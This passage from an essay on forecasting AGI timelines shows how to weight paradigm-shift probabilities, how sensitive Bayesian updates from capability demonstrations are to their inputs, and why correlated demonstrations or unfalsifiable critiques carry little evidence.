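A forecaster can estimate the chance of AGI if existing methods are enough and the chance if they aren't, then average the two, weighted by how likely each case is. In 2022 Alexander thought there was a 60% chance that AI would need a paradigm shift, and Marcus thought 90%. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2036 if existing methods are enough and a 30% chance if they aren't. Alexander's estimate then gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30%, or 46%, and Marcus's gives 34%. If needing a new method ruled out AGI by 2036, the figures would be 28% and 7%. So how much a critique of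 language models should delay a forecast depends heavily on how quickly a replacement could arrive, and critics usually say much less about that.

Forecasts built this way tend to cover a wide range of dates. Ord recommends a wide range in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, because well-informed experts disagree so much that nobody should be confident of a narrow one. In March 2026 his median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong, but he uses it to argue for preparing for both early and late arrival, which a single date would discourage.

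### Where the procedure breaks down

The numbers in the café example are invented, and other reasonable choices give different answers. If the critique has a 95% chance of being sound and the demonstration is eight times as likely when the capability is real, the answer is 14%. With a 50% chance and a ratio of 20, it is 83%. Ord and colleagues admit that it is especially hard to estimate how probable the event is if the argument is flawed. Their method still helps with one-in-a-billion claims, because even a crude correction can change the answer a thousandfold. It helps much less when the starting figure is 12% and the decision depends on whether the answer is above 50%.

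The forecaster can at least choose the inputs before seeing the demonstration and then try several sets. If every reasonable set leads to the same decision, the exact numbers don't matter. If the decisions differ, the forecaster knows what to investigate, which will often be whether the demonstration was genuine.

Several demonstrations can also provide little more evidence than one. Two independent demonstrations with a likelihood ratio of 20 each would raise the probability of the café capability from 12% to 98%. But if the company filmed both in the same café with the same hidden helper, the probability should stay near 73%, where the first demonstration left it. Nguyen and Fithian found a milder form of this problem in METR's data. When the same AI attempted the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected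 if the attempts had been independent. A tester who reruns a task therefore learns less than the number of attempts suggests.

Some critiques shouldn't affect the forecast. Suppose the critic says only that the system doesn't truly understand its customers, and would say so whether the café made money or went bankrupt. No demonstration could count against this critique, but it also gives the forecaster no reason to lower the chance that the café will make money. To give one, the critic would have to add a prediction, for example that the system will lose money within three months in any café whose main supplier stops delivering.
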